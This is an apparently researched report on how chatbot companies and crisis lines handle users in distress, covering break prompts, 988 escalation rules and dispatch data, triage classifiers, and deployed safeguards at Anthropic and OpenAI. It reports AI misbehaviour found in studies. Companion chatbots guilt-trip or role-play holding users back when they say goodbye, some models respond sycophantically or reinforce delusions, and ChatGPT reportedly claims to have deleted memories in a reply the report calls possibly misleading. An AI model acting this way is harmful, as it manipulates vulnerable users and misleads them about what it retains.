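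Some trials have assigned people to use a chatbot rather than take a break from one. If regular use makes people worse off, there is more reason to interrupt it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on their social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial of 183 people with the same set-up. At a follow-up after four weeks, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

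*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a larger experiment that points to the opposite effect. The study, by the research network CESifo, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier. The results may differ because the studies used different chatbots, people or comparison activities. An average effect on people assigned to chat could also miss serious harm to a few heavy users, who are the people a break prompt is for.

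Even strong evidence that heavy use causes loneliness would not show that a pause helps. The user might spend the pause with a friend, but could also spend it alone, open a rival app or come back ten minutes later. A useful trial would record sleep, contact with other people and total use across apps, as well as how many users closed the chat when prompted.

Gambling is a possible source of evidence because operators already use pop-up messages and compulsory breaks. Games and social media apps also have time limits. The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot user who has lost track of time, because in all these products the company may earn more when people stay, and people may later regret the hours. A prompt could help by giving the user a moment to decide whether to continue.

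However, the usual measures of success don't transfer well from gambling to chatbots. A shorter gambling session is already a benefit because the gambler stops losing money, but a shorter chat may not be, since a long chat may have helped the user through a bad night. If a chatbot company reports only that its prompt reduced the minutes spent chatting, it still has to find out whether the prompt helps users.

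The comparison with gambling does not hold for an enforced pause during a crisis, because a suicidal user may lose the only conversation they are having, whereas a gambler loses access to a game. Nora has already refused the helpline, so a pause at 10:40 would not send her there, and it might teach her to avoid certain words next time. Without any trial showing a benefit, an enforced pause is very hard to justify when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. A break prompt for long, calm sessions is much less risky because the user can dismiss it.

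Deciding whether to pause a conversation is harder when the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion. A pause would temporarily stop the chatbot from endorsing the belief, and a manic user may need the sleep. But the user may also see the pause as proof that someone is trying to silence them. Correcting the chatbot's replies avoids that risk, so a company should try it first.

### Chatbots that ask the user to stay

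Some apps may soon suggest breaks, but companion chatbots have often tried to stop people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all by searching conversations for 60 common farewells. At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and in some groups of the longest conversations, more than half did.

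De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. The chatbots answered 37% of these farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or hinted at something they would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot had just taken. In others, the chatbot role-played physically holding the user back. Every app used such tactics except Flourish, a wellness app the researchers had included as a contrast because they expected it not to.

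These users had chatted with the chatbot for only four messages, so the tactics do not seem to require a long relationship. The test can't show whether the companies designed the replies or the models learned them from romantic fiction and other training data. The origin of the replies makes little difference to the user, and the company can correct them in either case.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers ran four experiments with a total of 3,300 US adults, using chats that they controlled. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, measured by time in the chat, messages and words. The typical effect was smaller. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so a large multiple could still mean only a few extra messages.

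People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger at being pressured, not because they were enjoying themselves, and some of the angry ones stayed to object. The tactics also made people see the app as manipulative and say they were more likely to abandon it, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. The experiments measured engagement and opinions about the product, but not loneliness, sleep or dependence. The participants were members of the general public rather than people attached to a companion.

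The results still matter for break prompts, because a chatbot's replies can counteract them. Suppose an app suggests a pause after three hours and the user types that they are going to bed. If the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, the user may keep chatting. A company should correct such replies, which Akpinar and colleagues' detector already checks for, before it adds a timer.

A badly worded break prompt could provoke the same anger. If people stay in a chat to argue with a chatbot that won't let them go, some may also stay to defy an app that orders them to leave. Nobody has tested this with break prompts, but a neutral message with an easy way to continue seems less likely to provoke anger than a lecture about screen time.

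A farewell is a useful signal because the user has already decided to stop, and the chatbot only has to say goodbye. But a goodbye from someone who has talked about suicide may be a sign that they are in danger. The chatbot should then ask directly whether they are safe, even though the question may keep them online. A rule against replies that discourage users from leaving therefore has to allow this question, and a detector that looks only for attempts to prolong the chat could block it by mistake.

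## How crisis lines decide when to escalate

Counsellors at the US crisis line 988 follow detailed public rules when deciding whether to keep talking to someone or send help to them. The line is a network of more than 200 independently run centres that answer calls, texts and chats. It received 23.3 million contacts between its launch under that number in July 2022 and spring 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

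The 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) lists what every centre must require of its counsellors. The Lifeline's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), defines the terms and adds advice.

### Two questions for everyone

Counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the person wants to talk about. They ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether the person has done anything to harm themselves today. They can use their own words. The 988 Lifeline's guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation, because someone who has already harmed themselves may need urgent help.

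Crisis lines ask callers about suicide even if they never mention it, rather than using a detector to choose whom to ask. A chatbot company couldn't reasonably ask someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it could set a very low threshold for asking, since an unnecessary question does little harm.

If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor completes a safety assessment. It covers the caller's desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting on it, and "buffers", such as people who support them. If the caller has harmed themselves today, the counsellor must find out whether a suicide attempt is already in progress.

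The counsellor then listens, fills in what is missing and works out a safety plan with the caller. The plan, ideally written down, lists warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and ways to make the caller's surroundings safer. Before the conversation ends, the counsellor offers follow-up contact if the caller needs it.

### From imminent risk to an emergency dispatch

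A caller is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes that, without urgent action, the caller is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon. A caller who says they want and intend to die, and who is capable of acting on it, may meet this definition. It sets no specific time frame. Two counsellors may judge the same call differently, as Drapeau (2024) acknowledges in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper from the nonprofit that runs the network.

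Even at this point, the counsellor has to try other options before calling an ambulance or the police. 988 Lifeline's policy requires "active engagement", which means building enough trust for the caller to take part in keeping themselves safe. The counsellor must then use the least invasive option that can secure the caller's safety, such as having a friend come over or sending a mobile crisis team, which usually includes mental health workers.

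An emergency dispatch is voluntary only if the person requests it or agrees to it without coercion. An involuntary dispatch is a last resort for someone at imminent risk who remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or for someone whose attempt is already in progress. In those cases the counsellor must request help with or without consent.

Counsellors must be able to reach a supervisor, not just a colleague of the same rank, at any hour. Ideally, they get the supervisor's approval before requesting an emergency dispatch. A supervisor reviews every dispatch afterwards, including those the caller agreed to, ideally within 72 hours. The review form covers whether the counsellor built rapport, tried to agree on a safety plan, sought consent and tried every other option.

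The centre also has to confirm that responders reached the person. A counsellor can stay on the line until responders arrive, or check with the emergency call centre or hospital. If responders did not find anyone, staff can contact the person again or ask a relative to check on them. The centre must document these efforts and its attempts to engage the person before sending responders.

### When somebody else makes the call

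Some people contact 988 because they are worried about someone else. The counsellor asks what the caller knows about the danger, how the two people know each other and how to reach them both. 988 Lifeline's policy also requires centres to try to contact the person at risk directly. They can do this through a three-way call, in which the worried caller brings the person into the conversation and the counsellor takes over the assessment.

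The caller may help afterwards, for example by staying with the person until an appointment or taking them to it, but the counsellor first has to confirm that the caller is willing and able. Counsellors can let a caller stay anonymous if revealing their name might put someone in danger, or if their identity matters less than the report, as with a passing stranger.

Dispatches are more often involuntary when a third party calls about someone at risk. In data from 163 centres for April to September 2021, Drapeau counted 1,316 involuntary dispatches and 744 voluntary ones after third-party calls about imminent risk. Counsellors may find it harder to get consent when they are not talking to the person at risk.

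### How often 988 sends emergency services

The Lifeline has long reported that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Drapeau's largest datasets support roughly that figure. They cover calls from 2019 to 2023, but not texts or chats.

| | Local centres that reported data | National backup centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency dispatches | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |
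| Voluntary | 16,779 (0.9%) | 10,125 (0.9%) |
| Involuntary | 16,402 (0.8%) | 7,281 (0.6%) |
| Person not found, consent unclear | 5,578 (0.3%) | 2,051 (0.2%) |

At the local centres, about half of the dispatches with a known consent status were involuntary. There was about one involuntary dispatch for every 120 calls, but this average understates the likelihood for a suicidal caller because most callers are not at imminent risk. The number of involuntary dispatches was about a quarter of the number of imminent-risk calls (66,209). This comparison is approximate because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately.

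In the Koko trial, users worried about the police read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. In Drapeau's data, involuntary dispatches were below 1% of all calls, but all dispatches together were nearer 2%, and the chance is much higher for someone who says they are about to act. An honest chatbot message to a frightened user would explain that counsellors try to agree on a plan first and may send help without consent if they think a life is in immediate danger.

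Counsellors can often reduce a caller's suicide risk by talking, without sending emergency services. Counsellors at one set of 38 centres recorded about eight times as many calls in which the risk fell without a dispatch as calls that led to one. In an earlier study, which Drapeau summarises, Gould and colleagues looked at 491 imminent-risk calls. In 39% of them, the counsellor judged that the danger had fallen enough to make a rescue unnecessary.

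These figures have serious gaps. Reporting was voluntary, centres recorded calls in different ways, and the number of local centres reporting fell from 92 to 20. Practice also varies between centres. In 2007 data from four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, which seems too wide to be explained by differences between callers alone.

Newer data from state mental health agencies also show that few contacts with crisis centres lead to a police dispatch. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025) reports a median of 1%. This figure includes centres outside 988 and leaves out ambulances, so it can't be compared directly with Drapeau's 2%.

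Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, reports that the rate of police and ambulance interventions quadrupled in 988's first year. Drapeau's totals can't confirm or rule this out because they combine several years, most of them before the launch, so a late rise would be hidden. Researchers could settle the question if every centre regularly reported its figures and recorded consent in the same way.

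### Whether people feel better afterwards

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, including nine of telephone crisis lines and seven of text-based services. Most of the crisis-line studies found less distress or suicidal thinking by the end of contact. The main exception was a moderated online forum, where 35% of 106 users said they felt better, 12% felt worse and 53% reported no change.

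In one of the more careful studies, independent coders rated the first and last parts of 647 calls to the US crisis line for veterans and found that distress, suicidal thoughts and urgency all fell. Using coders avoided relying on callers' own reports, which gratitude could bias, but the study had no comparison group. People tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have calmed down anyway. A Canadian study of 112 people who texted a helpline also found less distress at the end, but it had no comparison group either.

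A study of 1,507 monitored calls is more informative because it compared counsellors. Callers whose counsellors had taken a suicide-intervention course called ASIST were less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call than other callers. The passage of time alone would not explain this difference, so the quality of the conversation probably matters. A Canadian study found no significant difference between volunteers and paid staff.

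There is less evidence about what happens after the call. In a study of 376 callers, 44% of those whom counsellors had referred to mental health care went on to use it. So referrals often don't lead to care, even when they come from a trained person who has just spent time with the caller. In another study, 79% of the people interviewed after receiving follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. They may be right, but the study can't show what they would have done without the calls.

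Spahn and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and they call for randomised trials where feasible. Crisis lines probably help many people through the next hour, but it is much less certain that they prevent suicide attempts in the following months. A chatbot company shouldn't treat a user's call to a helpline as proof that the danger has passed.

### Using machine learning to order the queue

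When a text service receives more messages than its staff can read at once, a classifier can move the most worrying ones to the front. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes such a system on ReachOut, a peer-support forum. The system labels each post green, amber, red or crisis, and puts the amber, red and crisis posts on a to-do list for moderators. Moderators can leave green posts to other users, but should answer red and crisis posts as soon as possible.

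The best figures come from a telehealth provider rather than a crisis line. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes software that filters patients' chat messages by keyword, then uses a simple statistical model to identify possible crises, including suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 messages. It flagged 98% of the messages that indicated a crisis, and 66% of the messages it flagged did indicate one. A crisis specialist typically assessed a flagged message within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with nine hours before the system existed.

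The uncertainty range around the 66% implies that the system flagged roughly 800 messages that month. About 270 of them were false alarms, or nine a day across a national network. The implied specificity is about 99.7%, higher than the 99% assumed in the earlier calculations. The keyword filter may help by removing most routine messages before they reach the model. The system sped up the response, but its accuracy figures don't show whether patients did better.

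Other systems estimate how serious the risk is. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, by Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, describes a model that sorted sessions from krisenchat, a German text line for young people, into three groups: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced signs such as a method or intent. The study used 1,348 sessions, and the model was right 79% of the time. But the researchers had duplicated cases from the smaller groups in the test data to balance the three, so accuracy on the line's normal traffic could differ. Krisenchat did not use the model to make decisions in the study.

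A test on a regional US text service shows why such a line would worry most about missing people at risk. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) compared a neural network with a model based on word frequencies, then examined the errors by hand. The neural network missed fewer at-risk people.

A detector that is good enough to order a crisis line's triage queue may not be good enough to trigger a contact alert on a chatbot, because its errors have different consequences. In a queue, a false positive means that a person reads one message sooner than necessary and somebody else waits slightly longer. A false negative may only delay the reading, because the message is still in the queue. On a chatbot, a false positive can lock a chat or alert a parent, and a false negative may mean that nobody ever reads the message.

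### The case against sending help without consent

The strongest criticism of 988's policy comes from Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for transgender people. *The Problem with 988*, a report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues that the hotline helped to fund, argues that involuntary dispatches expose callers to police violence, forced hospital stays and lasting distress. It also argues that the possibility of a dispatch stops people from calling, or from being honest when they do. The report calls on hotlines to stop sending help without consent and to explain their emergency practices at the start of every conversation.

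Their evidence includes 26 interviews and a survey of 210 adults who had been through a mental health crisis or severe distress in the previous five years. The researchers recruited people by word of mouth and social media, and later only through people they knew. They aimed for at least half of the sample to be people of colour and at least half to have used a hotline. Just over half of the participants were transgender. The questions covered any crisis hotline, and 988 did not exist for much of the five-year period.

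Of the 86 people who had received help from a hotline, 55 found it helpful overall. Seventeen had experienced an emergency response. Eleven of them described it as consensual, five described it as non-consensual, and one was unsure. Twelve of the 17 called the response harmful and 11 called it helpful, so at least six called it both.

The survey can't show how common emergency responses are. One in five hotline users surveyed had experienced one, far above 988's 2%. But the survey figure is the share of people who had experienced one over five years, and most of them had contacted hotlines more than once, while 988's figure is a share of calls. The recruitment method may also have attracted people with strong views. The results do show that some people experience these interventions as serious harm, including three who reported an involuntary hospital stay.

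Fear of an emergency response may deter people from using hotlines or disclosing how suicidal they are. Among the 75 participants who said they were unlikely to use a hotline in future, 66 (88%, or 31% of the whole sample) wanted to avoid emergency responders. Of the 86 hotline users, 54 said they would not feel comfortable disclosing how suicidal they were if the line could have their location traced. These answers are about hypothetical situations, but the fear also appears in a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults cited by Drapeau, in which 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police.

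Leigh and colleagues also obtained data from the Trevor Project, a crisis service for LGBTQ+ young people that was then affiliated with 988. In the first ten months of 2022, it involved emergency responders in 316 of 127,599 calls, or about 0.25%. That is roughly an eighth of the rate at the local centres in Drapeau's data, although 152 of the 316 interventions were without consent. The difference is a good reason to study how the Trevor Project's counsellors work, but it doesn't prove that other centres could safely involve responders as rarely, because the Trevor Project's callers may have been at lower risk.

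The Lifeline does not seem to have published a detailed reply to the white paper, but Drapeau, the research director of the nonprofit that runs 988, discusses it in CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*. Drapeau calls involuntary intervention a last resort and doubts that 988 could end it completely, since someone injured in an attempt during a call needs a medical response. Drapeau also concedes that the data are imperfect and that the organisation had been less open before. In *We Aren't Going Anywhere*, Trans Lifeline says that it later met many of 988's leaders and recognised their good intentions, but still thinks that crisis care gives legal liability more weight than consent.

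The duty to send help arose because counsellors had sometimes failed to do so. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to calls at several crisis centres and identified 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of these cases and took no steps towards a rescue in ten. That finding led to the Lifeline's guidelines on imminent risk.

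The two sides disagree most about people who refuse help when a counsellor believes they are about to die. To settle this with evidence, researchers would need to know how many of these people survive because of a dispatch, how many are harmed by it, and how many others never call because they fear one. Nobody has measured all three. Studies of involuntary hospitalisation are relevant to the second number but can't provide the other two. The case for telling callers in advance what may happen is much easier to make because it doesn't depend on these numbers.

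### What a chatbot company lacks

On a crisis line, a trained person talks with the caller before anyone considers sending emergency services. That person can ask what a remark meant, suggest a plan and hear how the caller responds. A chatbot company's reviewer usually reads a transcript and cannot talk to the user. If that reviewer sent the police, the company could not truthfully tick several boxes on 988's review form, including those for building rapport, trying to de-escalate and seeking consent.

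A chatbot could attempt some of these steps. Many chatbots in the refusal audit already asked about safety, and a model can help someone write a safety plan. But the evidence that training improves calls is about human counsellors. Researchers would have to test whether a chatbot can judge imminent risk reliably.

People who contact a crisis line have also sought help, which makes accurate detection easier. Imminent-risk calls made up about 3.4% of the total at the local centres in Drapeau's data. At that prevalence, about 76% of flags from the detector in the earlier calculations would be correct, instead of 12%. A chatbot user may have come for company and never agreed to an assessment, so an intervention is more likely to surprise them.

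Crisis centres must seek formal agreements with the nearest emergency call centre and with any mobile crisis team in their area. According to CBS News, counsellors cannot track a caller's exact location themselves, but in rare cases they can ask an emergency dispatcher to try. In Drapeau's data, responders could not find the person in about 14% of dispatches from local centres. A chatbot company with users in many countries and no local agreements would probably have more trouble finding people.

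Under 988's rules, the company may most closely resemble a worried third party, since it has information about a user's risk but little ability to help in person. Counsellors handling a third party's call would try to speak to the person at risk directly, so the company may help most by connecting the user with a counsellor, which a report to the police does not do.

Several of 988's practices would still work well for chatbot companies. A company can have someone review every alert sent to a user's trusted contact and consider whether a milder response would have worked. It can check that the contact is willing and able to help before relying on them, and follow up to find out whether they reached the user, because sending an alert doesn't show that they did.

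### Giving a number or staying until someone answers

A person given a crisis referral must call or text, wait, and explain everything again to a stranger. In an accompanied transfer, often called a warm handoff, whoever is already talking to the person stays until the next helper answers and, with the person's permission, passes on what has happened so far.

GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the 988 crisis line answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, with rates in individual states ranging from about 57% to 100%. Since the line launched, the monthly average wait has stayed between 31 and 39 seconds for calls, but has ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts. Some people disconnect before anyone answers, because they change their minds or have a technical fault.

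A chatbot that displays a number and ends the conversation leaves the user alone while they wait for a counsellor. It could keep talking, offer to draft the user's first text to the line, and ask after a few minutes whether anyone has replied. It could also explain that 988 generally passes an unanswered call to a national backup centre after two minutes, and an unanswered text or chat after five. The chatbot could do all this without an agreement with 988, but it would have to rely on the user to say whether a counsellor had answered.

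A full accompanied transfer would require the counsellor to join the user inside the app, or the app to open a chat with the crisis line and confirm that someone had answered. Nora might accept this, despite refusing to call, if the chatbot told her honestly under what circumstances a counsellor could send help without her consent. The user should choose what the counsellor sees, because passing on the whole transcript without asking would reveal things the user had not agreed to share.

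Crisis lines would also need enough staff. If a tenth of the estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week reached a counsellor, crisis lines across many countries would together receive 135,000 contacts a week from them. The 988 line receives more than 600,000 contacts a month from all sources, or roughly 140,000 a week. A company that wants to transfer users on this scale should help pay for the counsellors.

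## What chatbot companies have deployed

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the policies of six companies in February 2026 and knew of none that connected suicidal users directly to a human helper. Instead, the companies gave users the details of outside services. They have also added reminders, alerts and systems that change the chatbot's replies. OpenAI has the widest range of measures, including reviewers who can alert someone the user knows.

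### Helpline banners and referrals

Anthropic uses a simple form of crisis referral, a banner on Claude.ai that directs users to helplines. A classifier, separate from the model that writes the replies, scans conversations and triggers the banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The helplines come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory covering more than 170 countries. The banner may also offer a five-minute safety plan that users can fill in while they wait for a counsellor. The plan comes from Koko, now a nonprofit, whose app hosted the 2017 referral trial. According to Anthropic, neither Koko nor the helplines see the conversation, and ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account.

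With these assurances, a needless banner does little harm, which matters because Anthropic also wants the banner to appear for fiction about suicide and for users who are worried about someone else. But Anthropic and the helplines share no information, so the company can't easily find out whether people who saw the banner got help. Anthropic's published protocol describes the detection system but doesn't give its sensitivity or false positive rate. It also mentions procedures for concerns raised in other ways, such as by a third party. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the danger is, but the protocol doesn't set out what they can do about it.

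Anthropic has published more about Claude's replies than about the banner. In December 2025, it reported how often three models responded appropriately, by its own standards, in tests about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
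| Real conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly, and asked the three newer models to continue them. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures how well it can recover from bad replies. All three models did well on single messages, so the extent of their differences was clear only in the longer tests. Anthropic has since released even newer models, and it ran these tests without the instructions that Claude receives on the website, so the results don't directly measure what users experience.

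The models did much worse when Anthropic continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and willingness to disagree. Haiku's training emphasised pushback, which some users found excessive.

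In a test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that 91% of a new model's replies met its standards, up from 77% for the previous model. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. That figure probably comes from this test, but the standards cover more than referrals, and ordinary conversations are usually easier than the ones tested.

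An outside test found that referrals to crisis resources can become less frequent after a safety update. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, protections that it switches on for users it knows or believes to be under 18. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers sent the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The table covers those 201.

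| Content of ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline, all 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| Names a crisis hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts | 88% | 77% |
| Names a crisis hotline, depression prompts | 63% | 3% |
| Gives any outside resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

A trusted adult may help a depressed teenager more than a hotline would, so the change is not all bad. The teen protections may not have caused it, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. But questions also became much rarer. Before the launch, nearly all of these replies contained at least one, usually to check the user's safety, and afterwards only 13% did.

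ChatGPT also offered resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. Some of these resources may only have been suggestions to see a doctor, since the testers counted general medical resources. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the tester to rate it on the App Store. A company can easily prevent this by turning off feedback requests whenever its crisis detector is triggered.

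### Reminders and locked hours

ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions on 4 August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI made the reminders more frequent for teenagers in July 2026, according to its announcement, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that the teen version is supposed to show a reminder after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period.

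In practice, the timer appears to measure the length of one chat rather than total time in the app. In nearly 2,000 prompts sent to the teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. A teenager who keeps opening new chats might therefore not get a reminder.

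OpenAI says almost half of the teenagers who saw a reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). This is one of the few published figures on what users do after an intervention, but it has no comparison group. Some teenagers would have stopped in those five minutes anyway, and others who stopped may have returned soon afterwards. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of calm sessions and comparing total use over the following day.

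Parents can also set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT is unavailable. These work like a cooldown, but they follow a schedule instead of responding to what the teenager writes. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers got round them by changing the device's time zone. A bigger problem is that a teenager in crisis during Quiet Hours can't use the chatbot, so the screen announcing the lock should include a helpline.

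### Switching models during a conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would hand conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the company's tests, these models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

Users noticed the switching later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded with a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), confirming that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models in the middle of a chat when the conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. The router chose a model for each message separately, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

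The main objection was that users would not find out about the switch to another model unless they asked. The Decoder also pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress. It cited one user's technical analysis, which found that the router often sent harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness to a stricter model. Some users found this patronising. One person's analysis can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that the trigger was broad.

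Turley's answer only partly meets the objection, because users can't be expected to ask which model is active if they don't know it might change. A small label on the reply would have solved this, although its wording would matter. "Answered by GPT-5" is neutral, but "switched for your safety" implies that the system considers the user at risk, and that judgment may be wrong.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Turley's statement reports what happened to people after the router redirected their messages. OpenAI's later list of safeguards, published with Trusted Contact in May 2026, doesn't mention routing, so its current role is unclear. Routing also helps less when the default model already handles sensitive conversations well. In 2025, many people were still choosing GPT-4o, the model used in most of the delusional conversations in the chat-log research, so a switch to GPT-5 probably made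 a larger difference then.

### Users who feel their companion has been replaced

In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. The companions kept their names and appearance but began to reject advances they had previously accepted. Many users wrote that their partner had gone cold or died, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

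*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, a later study led by Julian De Freitas, found that the update led users to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual. This feeling was associated with mourning and with valuing the new version less than the old one.

The Replika change shows that a safety measure can hurt users who are attached to a chatbot's personality, even when the company sees it as a technical adjustment. It doesn't show that switching models for a single message causes grief, because the Replika change was more drastic. It was permanent at first, and it removed something that many people had paid for. Changes to general chatbots can provoke a similar but milder reaction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model, people who were attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI made it warmer.

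When a companion chatbot switches a conversation to a safer model, the switch will probably go better if the new model keeps the companion's name and tone, but it should drop the romantic claims or delusional beliefs that made the switch necessary. A user in crisis may notice even a careful imitation, so the company could explain at sign-up that another model sometimes answers.

### Carrying warning signs from one chat to the next

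A router that judges each message separately can miss a danger that becomes apparent only over several conversations. To address this problem, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026. These are notes on earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. If a user later asks an ambiguous question, ChatGPT can take the notes into account and answer more cautiously. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion or dependence.

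OpenAI reports that its May updates made safe responses more common in difficult internal tests. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

These gains are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the gains are relative, the earlier system must have failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests, since a 50% gain on a score above 67% would exceed 100%. The same calculation for the 39% gain gives an earlier failure rate of at least 28%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher. The tests were deliberately hard, so ChatGPT would have failed less often in ordinary use.

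OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect. Users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary conversations worse. But this doesn't show how often the system writes a summary about someone who was never at risk.

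An error in a note can do more harm than an error in a banner because it affects later chats. If the model mistakes a short story for a confession, the writer may get guarded answers for as long as OpenAI keeps the note. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps notes or offer a way to read and correct them. Giving users access would help correct false positives, but it could also remind a vulnerable person of something painful or let them erase a real warning sign.

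A tester for the Youth AI Safety Institute told ChatGPT about sleeplessness, voices and secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget the disclosures. ChatGPT replied that it had removed them from memory, but also recommended talking to an adult. The test doesn't show whether ChatGPT kept a safety note separate from its ordinary memory, so either the reply was misleading or a user can delete the warning by asking.

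### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent may receive an alert by email, text message or push notification if the system and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations. The alerts initially focused on self-harm and distress. In July 2026, OpenAI added a notice for when it closes a linked teenager's account over violence. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced alerts about eating disorders.

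No parent received an alert from any of the Youth AI Safety Institute's new test accounts, either within the hour that OpenAI aims for or later. Testers played four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. They disclosed the problem explicitly within the first few exchanges and kept talking for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour.

Two older accounts did trigger alerts. Psychiatrists judged that 541 of the prompts sent from the first over several weeks called for a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Testers sent 251 such prompts from the second account after the teen version launched. These produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic concerned, but neither alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current.

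OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is.

Four alerts are too few to establish this. The older accounts had been linked for longer and contained many more messages, so the detector had more chances to flag something. A better test would be to link an account for two weeks, use it only for homework, and then make one explicit disclosure. If no alert came, the linking delay could not be the reason.

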